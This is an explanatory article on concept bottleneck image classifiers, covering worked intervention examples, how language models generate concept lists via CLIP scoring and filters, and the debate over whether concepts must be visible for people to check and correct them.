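# Concept bottleneck models with machine-written concepts: can people check them, and must the concepts be visible?

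## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first scores every item on a list of named concepts, such as "striped chest" or "white throat". It then computes the species from those scores alone. The scores are the bottleneck, because the photograph can affect the answer only through them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and modern form. Some face and animal recognition systems in 2009 already classified images through attributes that people had chosen, but they fell out of favour when ordinary neural networks proved more accurate. The literature has grown quickly since 2020. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, over 80% of which deal only with images.

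An ordinary network goes straight from the pixels of a knee x-ray to an arthritis grade, so a radiologist who doubts the grade has little to check. With a CBM, she can see whether the model registered a bone spur and what the grade would have been without one. In the original work, people chose the concepts and labelled the images with them. Now a large language model often writes the concept list, which can include items that nobody can see in a picture, such as "loud music". Researchers disagree about whether people can still interpret, check and correct a classifier built on such a list, and whether every concept must be visible for them to do so.

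### Two parts, three ways to train them

The first part of the model is the concept detector, written *g*. It takes an image *x* and returns *k* numbers, one for each concept on the list. The second part, the label predictor *f*, takes those *k* numbers and returns the label. The whole prediction is therefore

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The detector is normally a large neural network whose inner workings nobody can read. The label predictor is usually a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum of the concept scores, which anyone can read. A reader can therefore see how a score of 0.2 for "striped chest" affected the choice of species, but not why the detector gave that score.

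The label predictor receives either hard or soft concept scores. A hard score is 0 if the concept is absent and 1 if it is present. A soft score is continuous, so a score of 0.7 for "white throat" may mean that the throat is probably white or that it is only partly white. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed use soft scores.

To turn an ordinary network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resized one of its layers to *k* neurons and added a training penalty that pulls each neuron towards the human label for its concept. They compared three training schemes:

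- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The detector learns to predict the human concept labels from images, and the label predictor learns to predict the class from the human concept labels, never seeing the detector's output until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the detector first, in the same way, and then fits the label predictor to the detector's actual scores, errors included.
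- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a sum of two errors, the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

In joint training, the number λ sets how much weight the concept labels get. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme.

When naming 200 bird species, the independent and sequential models misidentified 24.0% and 24.3% of test photographs. The joint model misidentified 19.9%, and a standard network without concept training 17.5%. On knee x-rays, all three CBMs had a slightly smaller average error than the standard network. The joint model did better than the other two CBMs on birds because joint training lets the detector change what a concept score means whenever that helps predict the label. A score can then carry information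 about the species that the concept's name does not convey, a problem researchers call information leakage.

### A worked example

Take two North American sparrows, Le Conte's and the Savannah. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small CBM that tells them apart by six concepts. Three of the six are enough here. The weights and scores below are invented for illustration:

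Savannah score = 2.5 × striped chest − 2.0 × warm eyebrow + 0.5 × white throat + 0.6

The model predicts Savannah sparrow if the total is positive and Le Conte's sparrow if it is negative. The 0.6 at the end is the same for every photograph. Suppose the detector returns 0.2 for the striped chest, 0.9 for the warm-coloured eyebrow and 0.7 for the white throat.

| | Weight (invented) | Detector's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
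|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Warm eyebrow | −2.0 | 0.9 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| White throat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Constant | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Savannah score** | | | **−0.35** | **1.65** |

The total is −0.35, so the output is Le Conte's sparrow. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, and the list of contributions is the explanation. Here, the model chose Le Conte's because of the warm eyebrow. Given the scores, this explanation is exact, because the contributions and the constant add up to the total that decided the label. Many methods for explaining ordinary networks after the fact only approximate what the network computed.

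A person looks at the photograph and sees that the chest is clearly striped. She replaces the 0.2 with a 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The total rises to 1.65 and the output changes to Savannah sparrow. In an intervention like this one, a person replaces a concept's score by hand and the model recomputes the label without retraining. People can also use interventions to explore "what if" questions. In this example, any striped-chest score above 0.34 would have changed the label.

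The example also shows how an explanation can mislead a hurried reader. The eyebrow made the largest contribution, and that contribution was correct. The error was in another concept, whose contribution should have been large but was small. A reader will spot this among three concepts, but a display of the top few reasons out of several hundred may omit that concept.

A hard version of the model, with a cut-off at 0.5, would pass on the values 0, 1 and 1. The total would be −0.9 before the correction and 1.6 after it. The labels would be the same, but the total would no longer reflect the detector's uncertainty about the throat.

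Real systems differ from this sketch in ways that affect what a person sees. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) rescale each concept's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A concept that scores below average therefore gets a negative score, which can count in favour of a class if the concept's weight is also negative. Their display marks such a concept with "NOT". For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the strongest reason was "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted as support. To keep explanations short, they push most weights to exactly zero during training, leaving 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

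Rescaling also changes what an intervention means. In one of their examples, the model mistook a kitchen strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, partly because the image scored 2.70 for "a hat". Setting that score to 0 corrected the prediction, but on this scale 0 represents the average training image, not "no hat". Knab and colleagues describe a related problem in many CBMs, where a score near zero may mean that the evidence is weak, that the concept is definitely absent, or that its status is unknown. A person who sets a score to zero cannot specify which of these she means.

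Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with the joint and sequential bird models, whose label predictors take raw scores without fixed limits, so no number obviously means "present". They set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores to mark it present and to the 5th percentile to mark it absent. In another joint model, they mapped the scores to the range from 0 to 1. Interventions worked better in that model, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They also grouped related concepts, so that one answer about wing colour set "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing colours together.

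An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not represent cause and effect in the world. A concept therefore must be informative about the label but need not cause it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause arthritis but often accompanies it, so correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted grade.

### What the promises ask of a concept

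Advocates of these models promise that a person can read the reasons for a decision, check them, and correct them. People often treat these as a single promise, although each requires a concept to have different properties.

A person can read a model's reasons only if they understand the concept names and the list is short enough to take in. The label must also depend on the displayed scores, and each score must reflect the concept it is named after. These conditions don't require the concept to be visible. For example, "loud music" is a readable reason for classifying a photograph as a nightclub.

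To check a concept's score, a person needs something to compare it with. If she has only the photograph, she can check the score only for a visible concept, meaning one whose presence she can judge by looking. A non-visual concept, such as a sound, a habit or a fact about the class, can't be judged from the image alone. She may fully understand such a concept and still be unable to tell from the picture whether the detector scored it correctly.

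Correcting a concept score is the most demanding task, because the person must know the true value and the label predictor must use that value in the sense she meant. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain how the second condition can fail. Suppose the score for "curved beak" actually depends on clues to the species elsewhere on the bird. During training, the label predictor learns to use that score as evidence about the species. If a person then inspects the beak and changes the score, the model still treats the new score as if it came from those other clues, rather than as a fact about the beak.

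For this reason, Koh and colleagues said that the validity of interventions depends on how well the detector's concepts match the true ones. They proposed estimating this by concept accuracy, the share of concept labels the detector predicts correctly on images not used in training. They warned that a detector that relies on accidental correlations in the training images will still score highly if the test images contain the same correlations.

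### The bird photographs and their labels

Most of the evidence about CBMs comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a crowd worker, not a bird expert, judged 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The workers also recorded how certain they were and whether the relevant part of the bird was visible.

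These judgements are noisy. One worker called a belly red, and another called the same belly rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. Later researchers kept the procedure. Among them, Shin and colleagues (2023) found the original labels too noisy and noted in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that the vote improves overall performance.

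As a result, the usual CUB labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A sparrow photographed from behind still has the label "striped breast". Males and females of a species get the same labels even when their plumage differs. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the workers' original judgements and found that the two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only the judgements that workers marked as definite raised the figure only to about 84%.

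A detector that recognises the species could look up all 112 attributes in a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without checking the photograph for any of them. A detector that reported only what each photograph shows would be marked wrong wherever that differs from the species label. It might still score above 82%, since some of the workers' disagreement with the species labels comes from their own mistakes. The concept error of about 3% that Koh and colleagues obtained on CUB could therefore come from detecting attributes well or from recognising species well, and high concept accuracy on CUB cannot by itself establish that a concept score reflects the part of the bird it names. For their sparrow experiment, Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and verifying the labels by hand.

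### From human labels to machine-written lists

CUB also shows how much labelling the method requires. Its 312 attributes for 11,788 photographs amount to about 3.7 million labels, for birds alone. Koh and colleagues named the need for concept labels as a drawback of their method, and Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) observe in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that most applications have no such labels. Large general datasets would need far too many labels to be practical. The CBM that Oikarinen and colleagues built for ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs of everyday objects and animals, uses 4,505 concepts. Labelling every photograph for every concept would take over four billion judgements.

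They replaced human work at two points. The language model GPT-3 wrote the list of concepts from the names of the classes. CLIP, a vision-language model that can rate how well any phrase fits any image, provided the scores for training the detector. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, also gives saving labour as a motive. Conventional vision datasets take a great deal of work to make and teach only a narrow set of visual concepts, while CLIP needs only the names of the categories.

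CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and both vectors have the same length, so that one can compare them. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training, the encoders receive a batch of *N* images with their *N* texts and compute the similarity of every image to every text. Training then raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of all the others. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v* it is

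cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where *u · v* is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. The value runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. An invented case with two entries per vector shows the arithmetic. Let the photograph be (0.6, 0.8), the phrase "striped chest" (0.8, 0.6) and the phrase "plain chest" (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the similarities are simply 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, and "striped chest" fits better. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries.

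In a CBM, the score of concept *j* for image *x* is then the cosine between the image's vector and the vector of the phrase that names the concept. Some models pass these similarities directly to the label predictor. Others, including the one by Oikarinen and colleagues, train a separate detector to track them. In both cases, a person only has to type a phrase to add a concept.

A cosine is not a probability, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that the concept has a 30% chance of being present. The formula also scores any phrase, whether or not it names something a camera can record, so "loud music" receives a score just as "striped chest" does. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend their method only for subjects that CLIP handles well. For small specialised collections that already have concept labels, such as medical images, they advise a method that uses the human labels.

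## What language models put on concept lists

CLIP can score any phrase, so the phrases on the list determine what a model's explanations can contain. Two methods from 2023, Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) and LaBo (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, *Language in a Bottle*), set the pattern for having a language model write the list. Both used GPT-3, which is now several generations old, but some systems from 2026 still copy the Label-free CBM prompts and filters.

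### Label-free CBM: three requests and five filters

Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for three things about every class in a dataset: the most important features for recognising it, the things that most commonly appear around it, and its superclasses, the broader categories it belongs to. Each request included two worked examples to show the format. They ran each request twice and pooled the answers. The important features GPT-3 listed for "scuba diver" included "flippers" and "a diving tank". For CUB, they asked only for important features.

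The wording of the requests explains some of the concepts that the models list. The first request is for ways to recognise something, which can include non-visual features, such as the songs by which birdwatchers recognise many species. The second encourages models to list items from an object's surroundings.

The pooled answers then passed through five filters. GPT-3 wrote 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, and 142 remained after filtering. The table shows what each filter did to the list.

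| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Tests | Deleted | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it is longer than 30 characters | text only | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| 2 | its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | text only | 10 | "a cat", "truck driver" |
| 3 | its similarity to another concept exceeds 0.9 | text only | 10 | "the ocean" (too close to "the sea") |
| 4 | its five best-matching training images have a low average CLIP score | images, through CLIP | 7 | "a mechanic", "long legs" |
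| 5 | the trained detector's scores do not follow CLIP's scores closely enough | images, through CLIP | 5 | "a bed", "a wheel" |

The second filter prevents circular explanations, such as classifying a picture as a cat because it shows "a cat". Without any filters, the concepts with the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

None of the five filters tests whether a person could see the concept. The first three don't use images. The fourth does, but its cut-off for birds was an average CLIP similarity of 0.26, so "a loud, harsh cry" stays on the list if five of about 5,900 training photographs happen to match the phrase well enough. The fifth compares the detector with CLIP on images held back from training, so "loud music" passes if CLIP consistently scores it high on photographs of nightclubs and the detector learns to do the same.

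The CIFAR-10 deletions show that these tests relate only loosely to visibility. They removed "legs" and "a wheel", which are both easy to see. They kept "an engine", although a car's engine is normally under the bonnet, and removed "a strong engine" only because it resembled "an engine". The third filter also removed "a furry, four-legged animal" as a duplicate of "a large, four-legged mammal", although only the first mentions fur.

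On ImageNet, the filters that use images made little difference to the number of concepts. With all five filters on, one run produced 4,380 concepts. Switching off only the duplicate filter raised that to 6,515, and switching off only the length filter raised it to 5,347. Switching off either image filter alone added fewer than 100. Each image filter can catch concepts that the other misses, so these last two figures understate their combined effect. Accuracy barely changed in most of these tests, as Oikarinen and colleagues had expected, because they designed the filters to make explanations readable and to save computation.

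### LaBo: many sentences, then a selection

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 for descriptions, with prompts such as "describe what the black-throated sparrow looks like". They cut the resulting sentences into shorter phrases and removed the class names. This produces far more candidates than a model needs, so the main work lies in choosing among them. For each class, LaBo selects a set *C* from the candidates *S* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

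F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the selected concepts *c*, and D(c) measures how well a concept separates the classes. The method averages the concept's CLIP similarity over each class's training images, converts the averages into shares *p* that add up to 1, and sums p · log p over all classes to get D(c). In an invented example with three classes, "This is an animal" fits all of them equally, so each share is 1/3 and D is −1.10. "Black throat" has shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so D is −0.95. A higher D means better separation, so "black throat" is the better choice.

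The second sum runs over all candidates *s*. For each candidate, φ measures how similar its text is to the closest concept already selected. The sum is higher when the selection covers everything GPT-3 wrote about the class, and near-repetitions add little to it. Once "Pink gills" is in the set, adding "Gills are bright pink" hardly raises the total. α and β set the balance between the two aims. Functions with this property of diminishing returns are called submodular, and a simple procedure that adds one concept at a time usually finds a good selection.

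The first term uses CLIP to score phrases against images, while the second compares only the text of the phrases. A phrase about birdsong can score well on both if its CLIP score is higher for some species than for others and its wording differs from that of the phrases already chosen.

### What got through

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives the two best-known examples of non-visual concepts in Label-free CBM, "loud music" and "location". "Location" is odd for another reason too, since every photograph has a location and the word does not specify one.

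Debole and colleagues collected further examples from the filtered CUB lists of three methods. All nine items they label non-visual are sounds, including "loud, rasping voice" in Label-free CBM and "song is a trill" in LaBo. Label-free CBM did not use the request about surroundings for its bird list, so that request cannot have produced its examples. The LaBo item is in the list even though LaBo's prompts asked about appearance.

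Language models also list items that have little to do with recognising a bird. One is "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond on a scale for minerals. Another is "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses". This was presumably meant for Anna's hummingbird, which is named after a French duchess, Anna Masséna, not the American painter. Items like this can be false as well as invisible, and a reader cannot check them against the photograph.

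VLG-CBM gets its candidate concepts from the same kind of prompts as Label-free CBM, then drops any concept that an object detector never finds in the training images. Debole and colleagues still found "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" on its list of bird concepts.

The items below, all written by language models, fall into several kinds. This grouping is informal and does not come from any of these papers.

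| Kind | Examples | What a photograph can show |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part or attribute | "a steering wheel", "a red head" | The feature itself, if it is in view |
| Setting | "a gas station", "hollow trees or stumps" | The place, if the frame includes it |
| Sound or smell | "loud music", "a loud, harsh cry" | At most a likely source, such as a loudspeaker |
| Behaviour | "cawing can be quite loud and annoying" | One moment of it, such as an open beak |
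| Function | "seats for legislators" | The seats, but not who uses them |
| Encyclopedic fact | "found in some parts of Africa" | Usually nothing that settles it |
| Evaluation | "adds color and life to our forests" | The forest, but not whether the praise is fair |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The item about cawing combines a behaviour, a sound and a judgement of both. "Good acoustics", which Label-free CBM used for a class in its scene-recognition model, is a judgement about sound. In the same model, "a menu with inexpensive items" is visible only if the photograph is sharp enough to read the prices, so whether a person can check such an item depends on the picture as well as the phrase.

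### Several claims in one concept

In *V2C-CBM* (2025), He, Zhu and colleagues object to non-visual concepts and to verbose ones, which pack several attributes into a single concept. Their example is a language model's concept for the passionflower, which describes it as "known for its sweet fragrance" and then compares the smell to that of passion fruit. The LaBo concepts they show for a bird include "small, sparrow-like bird with a streaked brown back".

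That last phrase describes size, general shape, pattern and colour, but the model gives it one score. He and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell which of these attributes the model used. Correcting the score is also awkward. If the bird is small and its back is streaked but grey, neither "present" nor "absent" is right, and a value in between is as ambiguous as any soft score.

Label-free CBM's 30-character limit removes most phrases of this length, but "a large, four-legged mammal" fits within it and still combines a size, a number of legs and a category. He et al. build their concepts from common words, without language models. These concepts are shorter, but a filter meant to remove non-visual ones let through "common bird", and a photograph cannot show how common a bird is.

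### How long the lists are, and how much of them is non-visual

The usual list for the CUB bird dataset has 112 attributes chosen by people. Oikarinen and colleagues report 211 machine-written concepts for the same birds, whereas Debole and colleagues give 370 for the same method. If the 370 were counted at an earlier stage of filtering, some of the strange items may have been removed before the final model. VLG-CBM has 723 concepts. LaBo has at least 2,000, and up to 10,000 with 50 for each species. At five seconds per concept, a person would need almost 14 hours to read all 10,000 once.

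Lists for other datasets vary widely in length because each additional class adds candidate concepts. Label-free CBM used 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 824 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and 2,202 for Places365, a collection of scenes.

No one seems to have published the share of non-visual items on a complete Label-free CBM list. Debole and colleagues quote three sounds from its bird list, which are about 1% of the items, whichever total is right. They chose these as examples, so the true share could be much higher. Yang and colleagues asked people to judge LaBo's concepts and listed "non-visual" as one reason to call a concept invalid.

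The closest evidence to a count of non-visual concepts comes from *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024), which examined which descriptions vision-language models rely on and separated visual ones from non-visual ones such as habitat. It studied 19 cases in which the informative descriptions alone clearly improved classification, and in 15 of them non-visual information dominated or contributed significantly. This suggests that CLIP and similar models respond to non-visual descriptions often enough for a filter based on CLIP scores to keep them. The study did not measure how many such descriptions language models write.

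### What later systems changed

Much of the 2023 procedure is still in use. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reuses the lists GPT-3 wrote for Label-free CBM. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) replaces GPT-3 with GPT-4 but keeps the request for things around the object and a filter that removes concepts that match the images poorly. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps all three requests and describes only filters that test text. Its length limit is 30 tokens instead of 30 characters, which allows much longer phrases because a token is a word or part of a word.

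Some researchers have adapted the procedure to a specialised subject. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to filter them. A concept passes the image test if its similarity to at least one training image reaches 0.2.

The list still varies between runs when a newer language model writes it. Oikarinen and colleagues had found that a second run gave their ImageNet model different concepts and weights, with almost the same accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five separate lists for CIFAR-100 with a version of GPT-3.5. On average, the model wrote 26.42 concepts per class, and 17.49 remained after filtering. Two people who use the same method can therefore get different explanations for the same photograph.

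Other researchers have changed what they ask the language model for. *Rounded or Streamlined* (2026) first has the model name an object's parts and then asks for attributes of each part, which makes the list less likely to include songs and history. *Self Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision Language Critics* (2025) revises the list repeatedly, using feedback from a vision-language model. Still other methods don't use a language model's list. *DCBM* (2024) finds concepts in the images, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) find them inside an already trained classifier.

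Language models can return some non-visual descriptions even when asked for visual ones. This happened in *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (2025), which uses machine-written concepts to recognise classes without training images of them.

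## Arguments over whether a concept must be visible

Some researchers want to keep items like "loud music" off concept lists. Others reply that a list limited to what an object detector can find leaves out much of what people understand from a picture. The two positions are hard to compare, partly because researchers use the word "grounded" for at least four different claims about a concept.

### Four meanings of "grounded"

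To say that "striped chest" is grounded in a bird classifier can mean that:

- the words name something people can perceive;
- the detector's score tracks the concept, so that it is high for birds with striped chests and low for other birds;
- the score depends on the right part of the image, which is the chest and not the beak or the background;
- a person can confirm or reject the concept by looking at this photograph.

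A reader can judge the wording of the concepts from the concept list alone. She needs test images with correct labels to judge the scores. To judge which part of the image a score depends on, she also needs to know where the relevant body part, such as the chest, is in each photograph. The distinction between visible and non-visual concepts concerns only what a person can confirm, which varies with the photograph and the person.

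A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, show a classifier that correctly identified two concepts, though its strongest evidence for each was in the wrong part of the image. The strongest evidence for the inner side of a lampshade was on the lamp's stem, and the strongest evidence for a cat's leg was in the background. A person who compared the two scores with the photographs would have found no error. Yan and colleagues add that even a heatmap centred on the right spot is not conclusive, because a network's features at one location can carry information from elsewhere in the image.

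### The case for requiring visibility

Srivastava and colleagues object that non-visual concepts make a model's concept predictions less faithful. They state the objection in a sentence and do not spell out the reasoning. As far as checking is concerned, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. To check a concept's score, a person compares it with what she knows about the concept.
2. In an image task, she knows only what the image shows.
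3. The image does not settle whether a non-visual concept is present.

If all three are true, she has nothing to compare the score with, and no one can check a non-visual concept or reliably correct it. The argument leaves open whether people can understand such a concept and whether it makes the classifier more accurate.

The first premise is true of a single score, but people also trust instruments whose readings they can't verify on the spot. A nurse can trust a tested thermometer without already knowing the patient's temperature. Similarly, a researcher could photograph 500 bars and nightclubs, measure the sound level in each, and compare the measurements with the detector's scores for "loud music". If the two agreed closely, she would have a reason to believe the score for a new photograph. This comparison measures concept accuracy, which Koh and colleagues proposed, and it does not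 require the concept to be visible.

However, such a test needs labels from outside the photographs, and machine-written lists became popular because people don't have to do the labelling. The test also measures only average accuracy. If the detector is right about 90% of nightclubs, a person looking at one photograph still can't tell whether it belongs to the other 10%, so she doesn't know whether to correct the score.

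### What the person checking may know

The second premise fits a stranger who has only the photograph, but not a doctor who also knows the patient's history. The knee x-ray model that Koh and colleagues built uses ten concepts, including bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed joint space, and radiologists assess all ten on the x-ray. If someone added "previous knee injury" to the list, the x-ray might not show whether the patient had one, but the patient's doctor could look it up or ask. Likewise, a birdwatcher who photographed a bird may also have heard it sing. Whether people can check a concept therefore depends partly on who will use the model.

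This reply supports keeping the non-visual concept, but as something the doctor enters instead of something the detector predicts from the x-ray. A doctor who already knows about the injury has little use for the detector's guess. Entering the fact herself could help more than correcting a misread bone spur, because it would add information that the image lacks.

The doctor's answer would help only if the label predictor had learned from real patient histories. In a CBM built on CLIP, the predictor learns from similarity scores between images and the phrase "previous knee injury". Its weight for that concept would reflect whatever visible patterns CLIP associates with the phrase, so a true answer could push the prediction in the wrong direction.

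### Abstract concepts with visible cues

One objection to the third premise is that some abstract concepts have visible cues that most people agree on. Few people would hesitate to confirm "birthday party" if a photograph showed a cake with candles, balloons and children in paper hats. These cues are enough for most purposes, though they don't prove that the party was real, since the photograph might come from an advertisement.

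Full access to the evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. In one of the user studies by Bogani and colleagues, participants could read the whole text of an email, yet whether it showed "time pressure" was partly a matter of opinion. It is safer to weaken the premise and say only that images usually leave more doubt about non-visual concepts than about visible ones.

Where the cues are good, the list can contain either the abstract concept or the cues themselves. The cues usually make checking easier. If "birthday party" scores high for a photograph of a business lunch, a reader can see that the score is wrong but not what caused it. If the list contains "a cake with candles", "balloons" and "paper hats" instead, she can see which of them scored high and correct that score. The abstract concept has the same drawback as the verbose phrases that He and colleagues criticised, because a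 single score stands for several observations.

The abstract concept has an advantage when the cues are too varied to list. A birthday party may have no cake or balloons, and a person can still recognise it from a cue that the writer of the list didn't foresee.

### Facts about the whole class

The argument that a concept must be visible does not seem to apply at all to a fact that is true of every member of a class. Suppose a snake classifier has the concept "venomous". A person who recognises a coral snake in the photograph can check the concept's score by looking up whether coral snakes are venomous, even though nothing in the picture shows venom.

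The difficulty is the order of the steps. Write *y* for the species and *c* for the concept. Because the fact belongs to the species, its value follows from the species by a look-up table *h*:

c = h(y).

The model works in the opposite direction, predicting *y* from *c*. A person can use the table to check *c* only if she already knows *y*, in which case she doesn't need the model's answer. As a reason for the classification, "venomous" repeats part of the label and gives no information about this particular snake.

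Correcting the score has the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 100 species in the classifier are venomous. When the person sets "venomous" to 1, she steers the model towards those 20. The prediction may well improve, but only because she has given the model part of the answer.

She may be able to check the score without knowing the exact species. For example, she may see a rattle on the snake's tail and know that all rattlesnakes are venomous. This is a real check, but it relies on the rattle, which could itself have been on the list of concepts.

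Because CUB's concept labels are set at the species level, many of its visible concepts are also facts about the class. But a photograph can contradict a label such as "black wings", for example by showing a crow with white ones, while no ordinary photograph of a coral snake could contradict "venomous". The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used avoid the problem because each concept label, such as a bone-spur score, describes one particular knee, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different labels.

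### The case for contextual, relational and abstract concepts

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues take the opposing view. They distinguish bottom-up methods, which take concepts from the images, from top-down methods, which start with a list written by an expert or a language model. They count VLG-CBM as bottom-up, presumably because an object detector filters its list. In their view, grounding concepts in images this way cannot capture non-visual concepts. They include contextual cues and abstract, relational concepts in this group, and consider them often critical for high-level understanding.

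The objection arises because an object detector draws a box around each thing it finds, and some facts about a picture have no natural box. If a concept needs a box to stay on the list, the list will be biased towards objects and their parts, even for tasks that depend on how those objects are arranged or what the scene means. The explanation may then leave out the reason a person would have given.

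But contextual and relational concepts are usually visible. Anyone can see that a bird is standing in shallow water or that one person is handing money to another. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, also argue that isolated concepts miss the relations between things, and their example is a visible relation. The concepts "a cat" and "moss-covered branch" fit both a picture of a cat standing on a branch and one of a cat walking under it. A person can see that "A cat stands on a moss-covered branch" fits only the first picture.

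Their method has a large vision-language model describe an image as a set of such triplets, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. The model then answers a question about the image from the triplets alone, so they act as the bottleneck. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the triplets from one model scored 3.51 out of 5 for quality, against 1.65 for the concepts of a CBM built on the same model. The model writes new triplets for each question, so relations alone may not explain the difference. Still, this work supports adding relations to the list, and a list of relations can consist entirely of things people can see.

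Tapli and colleagues also argue that experts should be able to write their own concept lists. Their example is a hematologist who defines morphological features for classifying blood cells. These features describe the cell's shape and structure, which the hematologist sees under a microscope, so the example is a good argument for letting experts choose the concepts but doesn't show that the list needs non-visual ones.

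The objection is stronger for abstract concepts, because removing "formal occasion" from a list does not stop the detector's underlying network from responding to suits and chandeliers as a group. It is unclear how much a model loses without abstract concepts, because the experiments by Tapli and colleagues compare whole lists, including lists of random words, and do not isolate the abstract items. Detector filters are also less strict than the objection implies, since the one in VLG-CBM kept "loud, rasping voice".

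### An abstract label with visible concepts

Visual privacy recognition is a useful test of whether high-level understanding requires abstract concepts in the bottleneck, because its labels are abstract. The task is to identify which kinds of private information a photograph would reveal if posted online. Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriCBMs* that different objects can reveal the same kind of information, and that the same type of object can reveal different kinds.

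Pei and colleagues nevertheless asked GPT-4o for visual concepts. For each privacy category, they kept 100 candidates and ranked them by how much closer their wording was to that category than to any other. They took the top 45, sorted them into 30 groups of similar meaning, and kept one from each group. One of their two datasets has 67 privacy categories, so its list has 2,010 entries. These steps compare only text, so whether the concepts are visible depends on whether GPT-4o followed the request.

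The model scores each concept on the whole image and on a grid of nine regions, because a private detail may take up only a small part of a photograph. The table compares it with two simpler models that use the same image encoder. Macro-F1 is the average across all categories of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Mean average precision measures how well a model ranks the photographs for each category, regardless of the cut-off it uses for a yes.

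| Model | Macro-F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts, linear classifier | 44.5% | 66.5% |
| Concepts scored on the whole image | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Concepts scored on the image and its regions | 63.5% | 67.3% |

The concepts hardly changed the ranking, so most of the gain must come from better yes-or-no decisions. A model asked to work through visible concepts did at least as well on an abstract task as a similar model without concepts, which matters more for the dispute about visibility. The label can be abstract while the concepts are visible, and the label predictor can learn which visible cues count towards it.

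The study gives less evidence on whether people could check those cues, because three AI models, not people, rated the concepts. They rated the top three concepts for each of 12 photographs, giving an average of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for LaBo's concepts on the same photographs.

Pei and colleagues found it hard to write distinctive concepts for the category "safe", because anything in a harmless photograph may also appear in a private one. They therefore gave "safe" no concepts, and the model assigns it only when no privacy category passes its cut-off. A photograph is safe because certain things are absent, which a list of things to look for can capture only indirectly.

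### Four concepts on trial

The table applies the four meanings of "grounded" to four concepts, each in a particular photograph.

| Concept and photograph | Do the words name something perceivable? | What could the score track? | Which part of the image would justify it? | Can a person confirm it from the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped chest", bird seen from behind | Yes | The species, judged from the back | None, because the chest is hidden | No |
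| "Loud music", nightclub | Yes, by ear | Loudspeakers, lights, a crowd | None, only likely sources | Only as a guess |
| "Venomous", snake | Not by looking | The species or its family | None, only clues to the species | Only by identifying the snake |
| "Total of 17", blackjack hand | Yes, by adding up the cards | The values of the cards | All the player's cards | Yes |

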